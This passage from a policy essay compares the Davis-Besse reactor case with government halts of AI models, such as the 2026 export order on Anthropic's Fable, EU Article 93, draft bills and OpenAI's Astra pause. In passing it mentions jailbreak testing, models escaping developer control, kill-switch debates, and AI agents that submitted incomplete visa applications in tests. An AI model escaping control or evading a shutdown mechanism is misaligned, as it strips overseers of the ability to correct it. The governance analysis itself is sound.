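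However, tests of a model rarely settle the matter as the ultrasound tests of 69 nozzles did, because a successful attack proves a weakness but a failed one doesn't rule out others. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats the safeguards, but Anthropic still thought that someone eventually would.

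Article 93 also does not expressly provide for suspending a model during an evaluation. Commerce kept the models offline while it examined them. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The draft order for Davis-Besse would have worked in much the same way, keeping the reactor shut until the staff accepted the inspection results.

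The NRC's 2003 order on reactor heads let companies inspect during planned refuelling shutdowns, so no special halt was needed. An AI law could similarly require checks when a developer is already between stages, such as before it starts training a model or releases one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that he wanted compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Officials could enforce a fixed wait without evidence that a particular model was dangerous, but it would delay harmless models too.

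### A halt without a procedure

In 2001 the NRC had a rule for issuing orders but no written procedure for deciding when to shut a reactor down. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a partial procedure. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and then request a measure. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the case.

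That last step resembles the NRC's bargain with FirstEnergy, and it could go wrong in the same way if officials accept a promise like the dedicated operator before they understand it. Article 93 does not specify how the Commission should check whether a promised safeguard works, but the Commission is free to adopt its own procedure, as the NRC did with LIC-504.

Commerce had much less procedure to follow than the NRC. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). In 2001 the NRC's staff had written 18 pages of reasons for an order they never issued. According to Anthropic, Commerce's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company received the evidence only verbally.

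Officials gave little public explanation when they lifted the order, either. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quoted a letter in which Lutnick said Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The phrase suggests something had changed since 12 June but does not explain what. The NRC's acceptance letter to FirstEnergy also gave little explanation.

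Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedies when officials find a problem. Without such a process, officials' motives are also harder to judge. The June order followed Anthropic's public clash with the Pentagon, and the Stimson Center described concerns that governments could use such tools to discipline companies they considered uncooperative. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the flaw. A record written at the time could have helped outsiders choose between these explanations, as it could have at Davis-Besse.

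Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give courts the final decision on suspending an AI model. Only the Commerce Department could request a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* pointed out that a company the bill would regulate had written it. The bill would apparently have ruled out the June order, which Commerce issued without a judge's approval. Requiring that approval would protect Anthropic from arbitrary treatment, but it would slow officials down in a real emergency unless the judge could act within hours.

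The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would also let the government halt dangerous models. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's version "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Who supplies the evidence

FirstEnergy supplied most of the NRC's evidence, and some of it was misleading. AI regulators also depend on the companies they regulate for evidence, because those companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. Kierans and colleagues warned that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them.

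The AI Act lets the Commission check a company's account by demanding documents and testing the model itself. It can also fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information, with the same ceiling of 3 percent of turnover. But the NRC also had powers to check, and its staff did not watch the inspection videotapes in full. The Commission will need enough specialists to recognise what is missing from a company's account, and Article 93 does not oblige it to check that account.

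California also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty of $1 million is much smaller than the roughly $33 million FirstEnergy paid.

In June 2026 the evidence against Fable came from outside Anthropic, which avoids relying on the company's own account but creates other problems. Amazon, the reported source, had invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing power, and Anthropic had to respond to a finding it had received only in conversation. A government that relies on a third party still needs to repeat the test itself and let the accused company respond.

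Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess AI companies periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Some commercial pressure would remain if companies could choose whom to hire, because they might avoid evaluators known to be strict. The government could prevent this by assigning the evaluators.

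Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors knew about the rust in the air filters, but the specialists at headquarters never heard about it. Embedded evaluators would therefore need a quick way to report unexplained observations to experts, including those too minor to count as violations.

The task force may recommend rules that require incident reports. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August. Such an incident may reveal a weakness in a company's controls even if it does no harm.

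### A certain cost against an uncertain harm

FirstEnergy could predict that an early shutdown would cost millions, while the NRC staff could only estimate the chance of an accident. Officials deciding whether to halt an AI model face a similar imbalance, but more of the harm from a halt falls on people outside the company. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw.

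Some critics argue that the June order made people less safe. CEPA, a think tank, said the order had hurt the specialists who defend computer networks and angered Europeans. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He pointed out that the administration was cutting off close allies while loosening controls on advanced chips for China. Investors also warned the order gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

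These objections depend partly on what other AI models are available. Stopping Davis-Besse would have ended the danger from its cracked nozzles. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, an attacker could have switched to one of them, and the order added very little safety. If Sacks was right that Fable could do much more, the loss to defenders may have been worth accepting for eighteen days. The public record does not show which was right.

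American nuclear law bars regulators from considering a company's costs when they judge whether protection is adequate. Neither the AI Act nor the reported terms of Anthropic's bill set a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of cost. The EU's proportionality requirement would normally lead the Commission to weigh the burden of a recall against the danger. This is reasonable for a moderate risk, but for a possible catastrophe it would allow the cost pressure that the 1987 ruling on nuclear safety was meant to exclude.

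Officials may also worry that an order would harm the whole industry. Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. An NRC manager expressed a similar concern about nuclear power in 2001. A legal test that separates the danger from the industry's reputation would make this influence easier to notice but could not prevent it.

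Regulators can reduce the imbalance by using smaller measures. A reactor can run a little cooler, but for most purposes it is either on or off. An AI company can withhold one function of a model, limit how often people use it, or restrict it to vetted customers. Commerce turned to vetted access on 26 June, two weeks after cutting off every foreign user. Starting with that measure might have addressed much of the danger with less disruption.

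Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to build a way to shut down their AI systems. The strongest critics oppose having such a switch at all. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argued that the switch would cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. At the other extreme, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build such systems first.

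### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of capability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI acted before establishing what the model could do, which is the opposite of waiting for a known leak before shutting down a reactor. Its reasoning was close to that of the 2001 draft order, in which Collins relied on the fact that nobody could vouch for the condition of the nozzles.

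The table compares what officials, or a company, must believe before they act.

| Basis for a halt | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| NRC order with immediate effect | NRC staff, whose order the licensee can contest at a hearing | A violation or a potentially hazardous condition, with adequate evidence |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That a recall is necessary and appropriate, or, for steps to reduce a risk, a serious and substantiated concern |
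| June 2026 export-control letter | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk that the technology will reach a prohibited use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| OpenAI's decision on Astra | OpenAI | That it cannot rule out a critical capability |

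The NRC's test is the closest to OpenAI's, because a reactor needs a licence. The reactor's owner must keep giving the NRC reasonable assurance that it is safe, and the NRC can act if that assurance disappears. An AI developer in the United States or the EU can release a model without such a licence, so officials who want to stop the model must usually find something wrong. Uncertainty about whether it is safe is a much weaker argument for stopping it than it would be for a reactor.

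In the EU, a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability would probably not be enough by itself for a recall. EU courts allow officials to act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, as the Court of First Instance held in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The statement would still be good evidence, because the company knows its model best. The Commission could use it to justify an evaluation, and then act if the results substantiated the concern. It could also act if the company had failed in its separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Both routes apply only to models already on the market, and Astra was not on the market when OpenAI made its statement.

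US export controls might allow the Commerce Department to act on less evidence, because whether a risk is "unacceptable" is largely a matter of judgement. But the controls would block only foreign access, and only if a court agreed that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

Anthropic's bill would set the strictest test, and the draft order for Davis-Besse would probably have failed it. A meltdown might have caused more than $1 billion in damage, but the staff put the chance of an ejection in the extra seven weeks at about 2 in 1,000, and few judges would call that imminent. The bill specifies fairly precisely how large the harm must be but, as reported, not how likely. A disaster that would kill thousands could be well worth preventing even if its chance were only one in a thousand and nobody expected it soon.

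A government could not safely adopt "cannot rule out" as a standard without limits. Nobody can currently rule out every way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic objected that applying the June standard to everyone would stop all new releases. OpenAI had used the phrase about a defined level of capability, and the result was tighter control of work on the model, not a permanent ban. A workable law would need similar limits, which the NRC's reactor head inspections also had: a named danger, a response that fits it, and a way for the company to show that it has dealt with the problem.

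Apart from the June order, companies initiated the best-known pauses of 2026 themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay.

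A company can voluntarily halt an AI system earlier than a regulator could justify ordering it to. It can also end the halt at any time, and outsiders may be unable to check whether the reason for it still applies. FirstEnergy also offered to shut down Davis-Besse voluntarily, but then bargained for a later date. A regulator that relies on voluntary halts needs an order ready in case the company changes its mind.

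### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear regulation for ideas about governing AI. Most concern weapons, treaties or the early history of the atomic bomb, but a newer group deals with domestic safety regulation. Some authors in this group treat the NRC as a model for an AI regulator. Others want AI developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, as nuclear operators must.

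Kierans and colleagues consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to AI of the four industries they examined, because both technologies are useful but could cause more harm than any company could pay for. They cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance. They want AI developers to record how and why they trade one risk against another. The Davis-Besse case suggests that the regulator should have to record its own trade-offs and reasons too.

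Hatz also lists critics' objections to the comparison. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies dominate its development, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. She answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two things are not closely alike, because it can also show which policies are unlikely to work.

An order to halt an AI system would differ from the Davis-Besse case in two main ways. The plant's licence gave the NRC continuing authority over it before anyone suspected a crack. Regulators also have decades of records on how often pumps and pipes fail, whereas nobody has comparable figures for how often a new model escapes its developer's control. But even the NRC staff's estimate for nozzle ejection was uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, and a model with no failure record would be harder still to judge against a numerical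 limit.

The last difference is that an AI model can be copied, whereas Davis-Besse was a single reactor on one site. Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so the company could withdraw it in an evening. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and a recall would work only on people who chose to obey it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition. A regulator would have to decide on an open-weight model before publication, because an order issued even a day later might be impossible to enforce.
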